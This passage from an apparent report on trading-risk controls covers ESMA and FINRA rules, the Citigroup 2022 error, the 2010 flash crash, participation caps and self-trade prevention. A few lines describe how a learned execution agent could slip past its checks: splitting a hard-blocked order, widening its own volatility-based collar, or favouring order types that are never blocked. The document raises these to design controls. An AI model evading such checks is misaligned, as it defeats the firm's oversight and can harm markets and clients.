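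Size limits on child orders alone leave a similar gap, and ESMA says they don't meet its expectations. It asks for limits on the parent order, on each child order and on the running total, because each catches a fault that the other two can miss. If the dealer types 2,000,000 shares instead of 200,000, a TWAP schedule sends about 3,920 shares a minute, worth €196,000, and every child order passes the €250,000 limit. A €20 million limit on the parent order stops the mistake before trading starts. If the dealer types the right number but the slicing code fails and sends all 200,000 shares in one order, the parent order is within its limit, but the child limit stops it. If the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps buying after it has filled the parent order, only the limit on the running total stops it.

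If the running total included every cancelled and re-sent order, it would stop an ordinary algorithm about a third of the way through, based on Beason and Wahal's figures. A more workable total adds the shares already bought to those in open orders. The firm should take both numbers from its own record of the venue's messages, because an error in the algorithm's count may be what starts a loop.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

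The best-documented failure of these checks involved a mistyped order and a conventional VWAP algorithm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, traced the order through Citigroup's London systems in its *Final Notice* (2024).

That morning was a UK public holiday. A trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade in index futures. One of the tools for working out the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order management system, and put 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. Since one unit of the index was worth more than $7,600, this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

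The trader checked one field to confirm the size. That field should have multiplied the quantity by the index price, but the external price feed was down and the system had substituted −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the rest from hard blocks, which can't be overridden. A soft block on the value of the whole basket was set at $100 million, but without the index price it displayed only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode all the soft warnings in one click, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion.

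| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected on arrival in the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Started trading, then suspended | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The hard blocks stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the orders in the basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so 291 of the 349 got through. The algorithmic system rejected seven of those because of missing data and closed markets, and the VWAP algorithm began to sell the remaining $189 billion over the day.

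While it was selling, four controls suspended most of the orders. One, a collar around the arrival price, suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order was placed. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. The collar suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more and reduced the sales. In the example of the twenty child orders, a 5% limit blocks the tenth, and a 15% limit blocks none.

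People were slow to react as well. A desk covering for absent colleagues didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and another team's software filtered out most of what the team should have seen. The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, when the risk system showed a large and growing short position, and canceled the orders at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

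A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented all this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk didn't. Checks on parent orders can miss an oversized basket, just as checks on child orders can miss an oversized parent order. Here, each share in the basket had its own parent order, and most of those orders were within the limit. ESMA's later guidance on parent and child orders doesn't mention baskets, so a firm could follow it fully and still have this gap, although the exposure limits in Article 15(5) should help to close it.

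Within two weeks Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets, cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price limit to 5%. These are large improvements, but a basket entered at fifty times its intended size, or $2.9 billion, would still pass the new basket limit. A limit for a whole desk has to leave room for the desk's largest genuine trades, so it can't catch moderate mistakes in ordinary trades. Catching those mistakes depends on soft blocks and on people reading them.

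The FCA fined Citigroup's London company £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, fined it another £33,880,000. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. The PRA called the failings more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about weak trading controls between 2018 and 2022 (*Final Notice*, 2024). It also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them.

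Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German company €12,975,000 for lacking effective limits and controls against erroneous orders, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). BaFin held the company responsible even though it had outsourced its system for monitoring and managing algorithmic trading to London, as Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reports.

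The VWAP algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, and its slow schedule meant that it executed less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. A learned agent might execute more of such an order. An order thousands of times larger than intended would probably be unlike anything in the agent's training data, and nobody could predict how fast the agent would trade. A limit on the parent order, applied before the agent receives it, is therefore more important for a learned agent than for a fixed schedule.

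### Hard blocks and soft blocks

After the crash, ESMA and the national authorities sent questionnaires to a sample of EU firms. ESMA (2024) then launched a common supervisory action, in which national authorities across the EU examine the same subject. It covered how firms set their limits and used hard and soft blocks, who oversaw the controls, and what happened when firms outsourced trading outside the EU, as Citigroup's German company had done. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust. The action led to the guidance on pre-trade controls in ESMA's 2026 briefing.

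ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks, and also strongly recommends soft blocks. A limit that the trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block, even if it temporarily stops the order. Traders also mustn't evade a hard block by slicing the blocked order into smaller ones. Any change to the limit first needs a thorough review involving risk management and compliance.

The ban on slicing is hard to apply to execution agents because their job is to split large orders into smaller ones. If a hard block stops an agent's order for 12,000 shares, the agent still has to buy them, and it may well send an order for 6,000 and then another for 6,000. Even if the agent wasn't designed to evade the limit, the effect is the same as if a trader had split the order to get around it. A firm could pause the agent after a hard block until somebody has looked at the order, or add a limit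 on total size over a few minutes.

Soft blocks use the same criteria with lower thresholds. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override one, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's pop-up, which had one button for hundreds of warnings, is an example of what to avoid. The alerts should also reach the staff who monitor trading, who should look for unusual activity when several go off together. FINRA also recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons.

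A soft block needs a person to respond to its warning, so it is most useful when a dealer enters a parent order. A person can't sensibly confirm a large share of an agent's child orders, and software that overrides its own warnings effectively has no soft blocks. For child orders, a firm could instead pause the agent after repeated warnings.

Article 15(6) lets a firm submit a genuine order that its checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A firm that does this every day for the same agent has probably set the wrong limit, and should change it through the proper review.

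### Setting and revising the limits

RTS 6 sets no numerical values for these limits. ESMA expects each firm to choose its own method, document its reasons and use quantitative data. The firm should consider the type of trading, the instruments and venues, their prices, liquidity and volatility, and its own tolerance for risk. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the limits together, with help from IT.

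ESMA also says that firms should consider the potential impact of the "full range" of trading signals their systems act on, and whether deterministic or non-deterministic technology generates them. A stochastic policy, for example, is non-deterministic. The technologies ESMA names include reinforcement learning, deep learning and generative AI. Its wording describes AI that produces a signal for a traditional algorithm to carry out. The reasons for caution apply more strongly to an execution agent that chooses the orders itself, because there is no traditional algorithm between the model and the market.

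A firm can consider the full range of order sizes much more easily for a hand-coded algorithm. If the code of a TWAP schedule allows it to trade at most three times the scheduled amount in a minute, the largest possible order follows from the code. For an agent with a stochastic policy, the firm usually has to run the agent many times and look at the orders it sends. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 test orders are for 1,800 shares or fewer, and the firm sets its limit at 1,800. At about 130 child orders per parent, the average in Beason and Wahal's data, the limit would block an order in roughly one parent order out of eight. These blocks are a nuisance, but they give staff unusual orders to examine. A limit of 20,000 shares would almost never block an order, but it would let through a child order worth €1 million.

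ESMA expects firms to record at least how often each control triggers over a set period, so that they can find out which limits are too loose or too tight. The count is ambiguous on its own, because a price collar that never triggers may be too wide, or the agent may simply be sending orders at reasonable prices. Comparing counts between versions of the agent is more informative. If a collar triggered twice a month before retraining and forty times a month afterwards, the firm has evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed, possibly before the change has cost anyone money.

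ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, to measure the market impact of orders during the day and update the limits as conditions change. But if an agent's buying makes a share more volatile and the collar widens with volatility, the agent loosens its own limit. Capping how far the collar can widen would prevent this. Limits that people change by hand can also be left at the wrong level, as Citigroup's 15% was for two years. FINRA's examiners found brokers that didn't make sure credit and capital thresholds returned to their earlier values after temporary changes, and others that changed thresholds during the day without requiring approval or recording why.

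Many of FINRA's other findings concern badly set limits. Some brokers had thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, or couldn't show why they had chosen them. Some ignored how much liquidity was available and how long it took to recover. In the running example, sellers were offering 8,000 shares within three cents of €50.00. An order for 5,000 shares does little harm if new sellers arrive within a minute, but repeating it every second would soon exhaust the book. FINRA's emphasis on recovery time usefully adds to ESMA's list, which mentions liquidity only in general terms.

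FINRA also found brokers that excluded certain order types from their price checks, including limit orders for the closing auction and other aggressively priced orders. It treats these exclusions as impermissible. ESMA likewise says that all orders a firm's algorithms send to a venue should pass through pre-trade controls. Exclusions are especially risky with a learned agent because, if training penalises blocked orders and one order type is never blocked, the agent may learn to use that type more without anyone intending it.

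### Price bands and circuit breakers at the venue

An order that passes the firm's checks must also pass the venue's. Article 20 of RTS 7, as reproduced in the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, requires EU venues to have their own price collars and maximum order values and volumes for each instrument. Venues must be able to adjust these limits during the trading session. In exceptional circumstances, a venue can temporarily authorise an order above a limit at a member's request.

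These limits are a useful backstop for single large orders, but it is easy to split an order to fit them. The PRA describes an earlier incident at Citigroup. In May 2018, an exchange rejected an order to buy 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff split the order in two and resubmitted it. The first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction and pushed up the price. The exchange had also rejected a matching sell order, but staff didn't notice until the auction was over, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Execution algorithms routinely split orders, so a venue's limit on single orders constrains them very little. ESMA says firms shouldn't rely solely on the venue's controls.

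The venue's collar under Article 20 also checks each order separately, so it would let through the twenty child orders that raised the price by 10.5%. Circuit breakers deal with this kind of movement by halting or constraining trading when the price moves too far, whoever is responsible. A dynamic circuit breaker typically measures the move from the latest trade, and a static one from an older price, such as the last auction price. If both reference prices started at €50.00, with a dynamic limit of 2% and a static limit of 8%, the first fifteen child orders would pass and the sixteenth would trigger the static breaker.

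The EU is revising these rules. After the 2022 energy crisis, legislators amended MiFID II so that venues must also be able to halt or constrain trading in emergencies, and must publish more about how their circuit breakers work. In April 2025, ESMA sent the Commission a recast of RTS 7, known as RTS 7a, in its *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers*. Until RTS 7a applies, the existing RTS 7 and ESMA's guidelines remain in force.

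Under the recast, a venue with a central order book could choose between trading halts and price collars as its circuit breaker, though the separate collars on incoming orders would remain compulsory. It would need both static and dynamic breakers unless it could show its national authority that one type was enough. Some venues wanted to provide this justification only on request, but ESMA refused. Venues would also have to document how they set the limits and review the method at least once a year, taking account of liquidity, volatility and how often the breakers had triggered.

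Respondents argued that publishing details of when circuit breakers had triggered could mislead the public or help manipulators. ESMA agreed to drop publication, so venues would report this information only to their authorities. Developers of a learned agent could still use the published rules to build circuit breakers into a simulator, but they might have few examples of how other traders behave around a halt, which is harder to simulate than the halt itself.

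In the United States, the exchanges and FINRA operate a system called limit up-limit down, which sets a price band around a share's average trade price over roughly the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares priced above $3, the band is normally 5% either way. Venues can't execute trades outside the band. If bids stay at the top of the band, or offers stay at the bottom, for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

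Because the average follows the price, the band is better at stopping a sudden jump than a steady climb. If the twenty child orders arrived within a minute, the price would reach the top of the band at about the tenth order. If they arrived once a minute, the average would trail the price by only about 2%, and the whole 10.5% rise could take place inside the band. FINRA criticises brokers that ignore these bands when they set their own limits. A broker with a 15% collar on a share with a 5% band is in effect leaving the check to the exchange. A broker that copies the 5% band, with its moving average, has no protection against the slow climb either. It would need a separate limit measured from the arrival price.

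## Limits on an algorithm's share of trading volume

Neither the United States nor the EU has a general legal cap on an algorithm's participation rate. If the fund manager told the broker to account for half of all trading in the share until the order was finished, no rule would forbid it solely because of that percentage. None of the five pre-trade controls that ESMA lists as mandatory under RTS 6 compares the algorithm's trading with everyone else's, and neither does the Market Access Rule.

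Most caps on an algorithm's share of trading volume come from brokers and their clients. If a fund manager sets a maximum of 20%, the broker has to respect it, because Article 27 of MiFID II requires firms to follow a client's specific instructions. Supervisors encourage firms to compare orders with normal volume, but they don't set a figure. The 25% figure in the rules on companies buying back their own shares is a condition for legal protection, not a ceiling, though it is the number people usually mistake for one.

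A high share can still attract a regulator's attention. MAR's indicators of manipulation include trading that makes up a significant proportion of the day's volume, especially if it moves the price. But MAR gives no percentage, and a large share doesn't prove manipulation.

### The arithmetic

If everyone else trades V₀ shares and the algorithm trades x, its participation rate is ρ = x/(V₀ + x). Solving for x gives:

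x = V₀ × ρ/(1 − ρ)

At 10%, the algorithm trades one share for every nine that others trade. At 25% it trades one for every three, and at 50% it trades as much as everyone else combined. In the running example, raising the rate from 10% to 20% cuts the market volume needed to complete the order from 2 million shares to 1 million. The order might then finish by early afternoon, probably at a worse price.

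Several algorithms following volume at once can drive it up, because each counts the others' trades. Suppose n algorithms each target ρ and don't trade with each other, and let V₀ be the volume that involves none of them. The total volume V is then V₀ + nρV, which gives:

V = V₀/(1 − nρ)

| Algorithms targeting 30% | Total volume as a multiple of V₀ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | No solution |

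If three algorithms each aim for 30% of total volume and everyone else trades 1,000 shares a minute, the total approaches 10,000 shares a minute. If each algorithm bases its trading on the previous minute's volume, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,900 to 2,710, and reaches about 6,500 in the tenth minute. Four algorithms can't each have 30% of the volume, so they keep trading faster until one finishes or somebody stops it.

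In practice, a buying algorithm and a selling algorithm may trade with each other, which weakens the effect because one trade counts towards both targets. The formula fits best when all the algorithms are on the same side, for example when several funds sell after bad news, which is also when extra selling does the most harm.

### The 25% conditions for share buy-backs

A company that buys its own shares may push up their price, which can look like manipulation. Both jurisdictions therefore have a safe harbour, which protects a company from manipulation charges over how it bought the shares if it meets certain conditions.

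In the United States, the SEC (2022) sets the conditions in Rule 10b-18 for protecting a company's share buybacks from manipulation claims. To qualify, the company must stay within the volume limit and generally use one broker a day, stay out of the opening trade and the last minutes of the session, and pay no more than the highest independent bid or the last independent price, whichever is higher. Compliance is voluntary, and buying shares outside the conditions creates no presumption of manipulation, but missing one condition removes the protection from all of that day's purchases.

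The EU conditions are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1052* (2016). They too apply only to companies that want the protection.

| | US Rule 10b-18 | EU Regulation 2016/1052 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 25% of average daily volume | 25% of average daily volume on the venue used |
| Reference period | The four calendar weeks before the week of purchase | The month before the month in which the company disclosed the programme, if the programme fixes that figure; otherwise the 20 trading days before the purchase |
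| Exceptions to the limit | One block purchase a week; 100% after a market-wide halt | None |

A US block purchase must be worth at least $200,000, or at least $50,000 if it covers 5,000 shares or more. A third test, based on trading volume, helps companies whose shares rarely trade. The company can't make any other protected purchases that day, and it must leave the block out of the average. The 100% limit applies in the session after a market-wide halt of at least 30 minutes.

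The US safe harbour mostly doesn't apply from the announcement of a merger until the deal closes or the target's shareholders finish voting. It remains available for all-cash deals with no valuation period. In other deals, it covers purchases up to 25% of average volume or the company's average daily buy-backs over the previous three months, whichever is lower, with a similar restriction on blocks.

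The 25% limits in the US and the EU can differ a lot. The SEC's staff exclude foreign trading from the US average but include trading on other US venues. The EU average covers only one venue, and the Commission narrowed it further in an answer published as ESMA's *MAR Q&A on the application of the trading volume limit* (2024). That answer excludes trades made under a waiver from pre-trade transparency, such as very large trades whose orders the venue needn't display beforehand. Including them would raise the limit and make it less effective at preventing abuse. Suppose 2 million of a company's shares trade each day, 1.2 million of them on its main exchange, including 200,000 under a waiver. The US limit would be 500,000 shares, while the EU limit on that exchange would be 250,000.

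In February 2026, ESMA sent the Commission draft changes to the EU regulation. ESMA's *Report on the amendments to Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/1052 on buy-back programmes* (2026) proposes that companies report only aggregated transactions, and only to the authority for the share's most liquid market. The draft doesn't change the 25% condition.

Both limits use past volume, so a company can stay within them and still dominate trading on a quiet day. If it buys 500,000 shares when only 1 million trade, its participation rate is 50%. A company's purchases don't raise the limit during the day, but in the US they can raise it slowly because ordinary buy-backs count towards later averages. If others trade 2 million shares a day and the company adds 500,000, after four weeks the US average is 2.5 million and the limit has risen from 500,000 to 625,000. The EU limit doesn't rise this way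 because it uses a fixed average.

The buy-back limit is easy to enforce on a learned agent because the firm knows the maximum number of shares before the market opens, and a simple counter can stop the agent at that number. The counter has to include purchases by the company's affiliates, which may not appear in the agent's data.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of an algorithm that followed volume happened in US futures, on a day when worries about European debt had already pushed prices down. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The edited summary of the joint SEC and CFTC report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes an algorithm that targeted 9% of the previous minute's volume, "without regard to price or time". The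 sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, who trade very often but hold only small positions, probably bought many of the first contracts the algorithm sold and soon began to resell them. This raised volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. Over about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under its 9% target, the algorithm had to sell about 2,400 more contracts to keep up with that trading alone. The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes before the exchange paused trading for five seconds. It then began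 to recover, but the disruption had spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a penny.

The formula for a single algorithm can't explain the surge in volume. At 9%, the algorithm's trades add only about 10% to everyone else's, but *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The rest came from other traders, some of whom were passing on what the algorithm had sold. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) outlines one way this could happen. Market makers buy v contracts, keep a fraction q of them and hedge the rest by selling shares. Some of this selling returns to the futures market and adds (1 − q)²v to its volume. If q were 20%, every 100 contracts sold would generate another 64 of trading, and the algorithm would sell more in response.

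How much of the crash the order caused is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, pointed out that the order was 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. More than half of it traded while the market was rising, and it made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes Waddell & Reed, widely identified as the seller, as saying that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports the data company Nanex's findings that most of the sales came after the low and that the algorithm never "took" liquidity. Its orders stayed in the book until buyers traded against them, rather than trading against existing bids.

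Other accounts of the crash consider factors besides the order. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling aggressively as buyers disappeared. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in arbitrage, which normally keeps prices in different markets aligned, contributed. In 2015, the CFTC said that the futures trader Sarao had also contributed, and CME said it might review its position on the crash, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*.

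Much of this is compatible with the joint report, which says the algorithm sold 35,000 contracts before the low and 40,000 after it. The small share in the steepest minutes may partly reflect the algorithm's one-minute lag. If volume doubles in a minute, an algorithm selling 9% of the previous minute's volume has only 4.5% of the current minute's. The report's figures also make it hard to believe that the order made no difference, though the market might have crashed without it. Up to the low, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and longer-term buyers bought about 50,000. The algorithm's sales of 35,000 exceeded the gap of roughly 30,000 between them.

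A participation cap of 10% or even 25% wouldn't have slowed this algorithm, but a much lower one might have helped. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulated a distressed seller whose orders couldn't exceed a set fraction of the past minute's volume. For any given interval between orders, crashes almost never happened below a certain fraction, and longer intervals also made them rarer. The exact thresholds come from a simulated market, so a firm shouldn't copy them. But the effect of the interval suggests that capping the size of each order may not be enough. A seller that sends an order for 9% of the past minute's volume every ten seconds could sell about 54% of that volume within a minute.

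### Average-volume and market-impact checks

FINRA recommends several checks that compare an order with the market's capacity, but as effective practices rather than requirements. One, an average-daily-volume control, blocks orders above a chosen percentage of a stock's average daily volume. It can catch orders that a fixed size limit would miss. The 10,000-share limit in the earlier example would allow an order for 10,000 shares whether the stock's daily volume is 2 million shares or 20,000, although in the second case the order would equal half a day's trading. FINRA says the control is particularly important for market orders in thinly traded securities.

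A market-impact check estimates how far an order will move the price. A common rule of thumb is that the impact roughly equals the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. For the running example, with daily volatility of 2%, this gives 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%. The firm could require a person to review any parent order with an estimate above 1%. FINRA also mentions liquidity checks, which could compare the order with the shares currently on offer. FINRA expects brokers to base all these controls on their business and past order flow.

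These estimates are least reliable in unusual markets, so ESMA's suggestion of measuring impact during the session is valuable. Nobody can observe what the price would have done without the agent, but a comparison with similar shares gives a rough estimate. If the agent is buying and the share rises 0.8% while similar shares rise 0.5%, the estimated impact is the remaining 0.3%. A firm could halve the agent's maximum rate when this figure is well above the forecast. The comparison would have worked badly on 6 May 2010, because arbitrage spread the selling to the whole market. The firm should therefore also monitor the share's total price change since the order arrived.

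### What a learned agent needs

A percentage-of-volume algorithm has a fixed target, so exceeding it is a fault, but a learned agent may change its rate constantly and may have learned to trade at a high rate. On most days, heavy volume makes a large order easier to trade. An agent trained on such days could well respond to the heavy volume of a panic by trading faster, as the 2010 algorithm did.

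The agent therefore needs a cap outside the policy. ESMA wants firms to hard-code the limits of their hard blocks within an algorithm where possible. A limit cannot be hard-coded in a neural network, so the natural place for it is the conventional code that receives the network's orders.

The cap should be based on trading volume that excludes the agent's own trades. Suppose other traders trade 3,600 shares a minute and the cap is 10% of the previous minute's total volume. The agent normally trades up to 400 shares a minute. If a fault makes it trade 4,000 in one minute, its allowance for the next minute rises to 760. A cap of one-ninth of other traders' volume is the same 10% rate, but it would keep the allowance at 400.

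If the firm runs several agents in the same share, it should exclude all their trades from the volume used to calculate the cap, and apply one cap to the group. Otherwise each agent's trades would increase the others' allowances. The firm should also exclude large negotiated trades, for much the same reason that the Commission excludes them for buy-backs. Otherwise a private trade of 500,000 shares would allow the agent to buy more than 55,000 at once.

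Open orders have to count toward this limit, as they do toward the limit on an order's running total. If others traded 18,000 shares in the past five minutes, the agent may trade 2,000. If it has bought 1,300 and has orders open for another 400, its next order can be for at most 300.

Even this cap can rise with volume that the agent has indirectly caused, as in 2010, when other traders passed the same contracts around. A second limit, based on normal volume for the time of day, prevents this. In the running example, a 10% rate normally means about 392 shares a minute. If volume rose eightfold, the same rate would allow about 3,100 shares a minute, and the agent could buy all 200,000 shares in just over an hour. A ceiling of twice the normal 392 shares a minute would stretch this to more than four hours, which would give somebody enough time to notice the problem.

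On a quiet day, a tight cap can leave the order unfinished. An agent trained with a penalty for unfinished shares will probably trade right up to the cap in the last hour, and its dealers will be tempted to raise the cap. Before the agent starts, the broker should ask the fund manager whether finishing matters more than the cap, and set the outside limit accordingly.

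## Preventing a firm from trading with itself

When a firm runs several agents in the same share, capping their combined volume doesn't stop one agent from buying what another is selling. After such a self-trade, the firm owns what it owned before and may have paid fees on both sides. The venue still reports a price and a volume, and other traders' algorithms respond as if two separate parties had traded.

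A wash trade is an intentional self-trade. *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020), guidance on futures from the exchange operator CME Group, sets two conditions: accounts with a common beneficial owner (whoever ultimately gains or loses) must have bought and sold the same instrument at the same or a similar price, and the people involved must have intended this.

In a pre-arranged trade, two parties agree to trade before they send their orders. Eurex (2025), a German derivatives exchange, uses the term when the traders work at different member firms, and calls it a cross trade when traders at one member knowingly enter both orders. Both kinds can be genuine deals between different owners, but other traders get no chance to offer a better price. Eurex therefore allows them in its order book only if one side first announces the quantity and the orders follow 1 to 121 seconds later.

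### How two algorithms meet, and how the venue keeps them apart

Suppose the broker in the running example also trades the share for its own account. One algorithm is selling 400 shares left over from earlier trades, while another is buying shares to hedge an option. The 1,500 shares on offer at €50.01 now stand in this order:

| Place in the queue | Seller | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other firms | 500 |
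| 2 | The broker's selling algorithm | 400 |
| 3 | Other firms | 600 |

The buying algorithm sends an order for 1,000 shares at €50.01. It buys 500 from other firms, 400 from the same broker's selling algorithm and 100 from firms further back in the queue. Both orders were sensible, and neither algorithm could have predicted the match, because the public order book doesn't name the sellers.

Many venues offer self-trade prevention, also called self-match prevention, which compares the identifiers on two orders just before they match. If the identifiers are the same, the venue blocks the trade in one of four ways. The table covers the case where the buying algorithm first buys the 500 shares at the front of the queue, as it would at Eurex in a market with time priority.

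| Setting | What the venue cancels | Shares bought | Left of the broker's sell order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel newest | The last 500 shares of the buy order | 500 | 400 |
| Cancel oldest | The whole sell order | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cancel both | The last 500 shares of the buy order and the whole sell order | 500 | 0 |
| Decrement | 400 shares from each order | 600 | 0 |

The names vary between venues. Euronext's *Optiq® Self-Trade Prevention (STP) Functional Overview* (2025) lists the first three for the exchange's main order book, where "cancel both" removes both orders. Eurex's similarly named "cancel aggressive and passive" is a decrement.

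Cancel oldest suits an algorithm that is behind schedule, because its new order continues to trade. It has become the default at Eurex (Eurex, 2026), and CME Group's *What is Globex Self-Match Prevention (SMP) functionality?* gives the same default. But the venue deletes the entire resting order, however small the new one is. A buy order for one share could delete a resting 400-share sell order, along with its place in the queue.

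Cancel newest protects that place, but in a pro-rata market it can stop the buyer completely. *Enhancements of Self-Match Prevention* (Uvarov, 2025) describes a check of the whole price level in such markets before any matching, so the buy order would be cancelled before it bought anything at €50.01.

None of these functions prevents every self-trade. At Eurex and Euronext they work only in continuous trading, so two of a firm's agents can still trade with each other in the closing auction. Eurex and CME also don't apply them to trades that the exchange builds by combining orders in related contracts. CME treats these self-trades as unintentional unless it has evidence otherwise.

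### Choosing the identifier

A firm can use one identifier for each trader, each desk, or the whole firm. Identifiers for each trader don't prevent trades between colleagues. Identifiers for each desk prevent trades within a desk but let two desks trade with each other, which the firm may want if the desks really are independent.

A firm-wide identifier is the easiest to manage, but it would be a mistake for a broker to put it on client orders. If one client is buying and another is selling, the shares change owners, and blocking the trade could leave both clients worse off. Euronext applies its self-trade prevention function to client accounts only for sponsored firms. On its share markets, it also offers brokers a service with the opposite effect, which matches a member's new order with that member's existing order at the best price, ahead of earlier orders from other firms.

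Identifying the beneficial owner fits the law best but is the hardest to do, because an owner may use several brokers. If a fund buys through one broker and sells through another, neither broker can see both orders. CME Group's *CME Globex Self-Match Prevention* describes identifiers that work across brokers and clearing firms for accounts with common ownership, and Eurex has market-wide identifiers that its members can share.

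The check can fail even when the identifiers match, if the two orders carry different instructions. Euronext's main order book blocks the trade only if the instructions are the same, so the trade goes through if the broker's selling algorithm is set to "cancel resting" and its buying algorithm to "cancel incoming". At Eurex, the incoming order's instruction applies. Differences like this led an industry body, the Derivatives Market Institute for Standards, to publish a common standard. Among other things, the institute asks exchanges to document which products and order types their checks cover (Mondo Visione, *Derivatives Market Institute For Standards Publishes Final Standard For Self-Match Prevention*, 2025).

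### US law

The United States and the EU both prohibit wash trades, but neither has a general rule requiring self-trade prevention. The Market Access Rule doesn't require it, and Article 15 of RTS 6 doesn't list it among the pre-trade controls. US securities rules do, however, require firms to prevent patterns of accidental self-trades.

Two US statutes contain the basic prohibitions. Section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act bans wash sales and fictitious sales of futures. Section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act bans both trades that involve no change in beneficial ownership and matched orders if their purpose is to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. The broker bought its own 400 shares by accident, so it had no such purpose.

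FINRA's rules go further. Under FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, a broker may report a trade only if it believes the trade was bona fide. Under supplementary material added in 2014, unintentional self-trades are generally bona fide, but firms must have policies and procedures reasonably designed to review their trading and prevent "a pattern or practice of self-trades" from a single algorithm or desk, or from related ones. A firm can therefore break the rule without anyone intending a wash trade if it has no reasonable way to find and stop such a pattern.

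FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the smallest unit in the firm's system of internal controls. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014), a firm can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that information barriers separate the algorithms or that different people supervise them. FINRA set no numerical threshold for a pattern of self-trades. Isolated self-trades are usually acceptable, but they suggest a pattern if they occur regularly or make up a material part of a security's volume.

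In futures markets, CME's Rule 534 bans anyone from placing orders when that person "knows or reasonably should know" that the orders' purpose is to avoid a genuine position exposed to market risk. The guidance tolerates accidental matches between algorithms controlled by independent traders in different groups, if the algorithms operate independently and neither group knows about the other's orders. The firm must be able to demonstrate that independence.

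CME is stricter about one algorithm that trades with itself, or several under the same person or team that trade with each other. If these trades are more than incidental relative to the algorithms' own activity or the market's, CME Group may treat them as wash trades, though it gives no percentage for this either. It expects firms to change the strategy or use a tool that prevents such trades. CME's own tool is optional.

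Waiting between the two orders isn't a reliable defence, because the first may still be in the book when the second arrives. CME advises a firm with a legitimate purpose for simultaneous orders to complete one before entering the other. The firm may also break the rules without matching its own orders, by selling to a third party and buying back at a similar price to avoid market risk. A venue's prevention tool can't detect such trades.

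Deliberate self-trading can bring severe penalties. FX News Group's *CME Group suspends Vietnamese retail trader for five years* reports that CME charged a trader in August 2025 over orders in soybean and soybean meal futures, alleging that the trader knew, or reasonably should have known, that the orders were meant to avoid a genuine market position.

### EU law and venue rules

Article 12 of MAR depends less on the trader's purpose. Its first definition of manipulation covers any trade or order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. MAR lists trades that don't change beneficial ownership as one indicator of manipulation.

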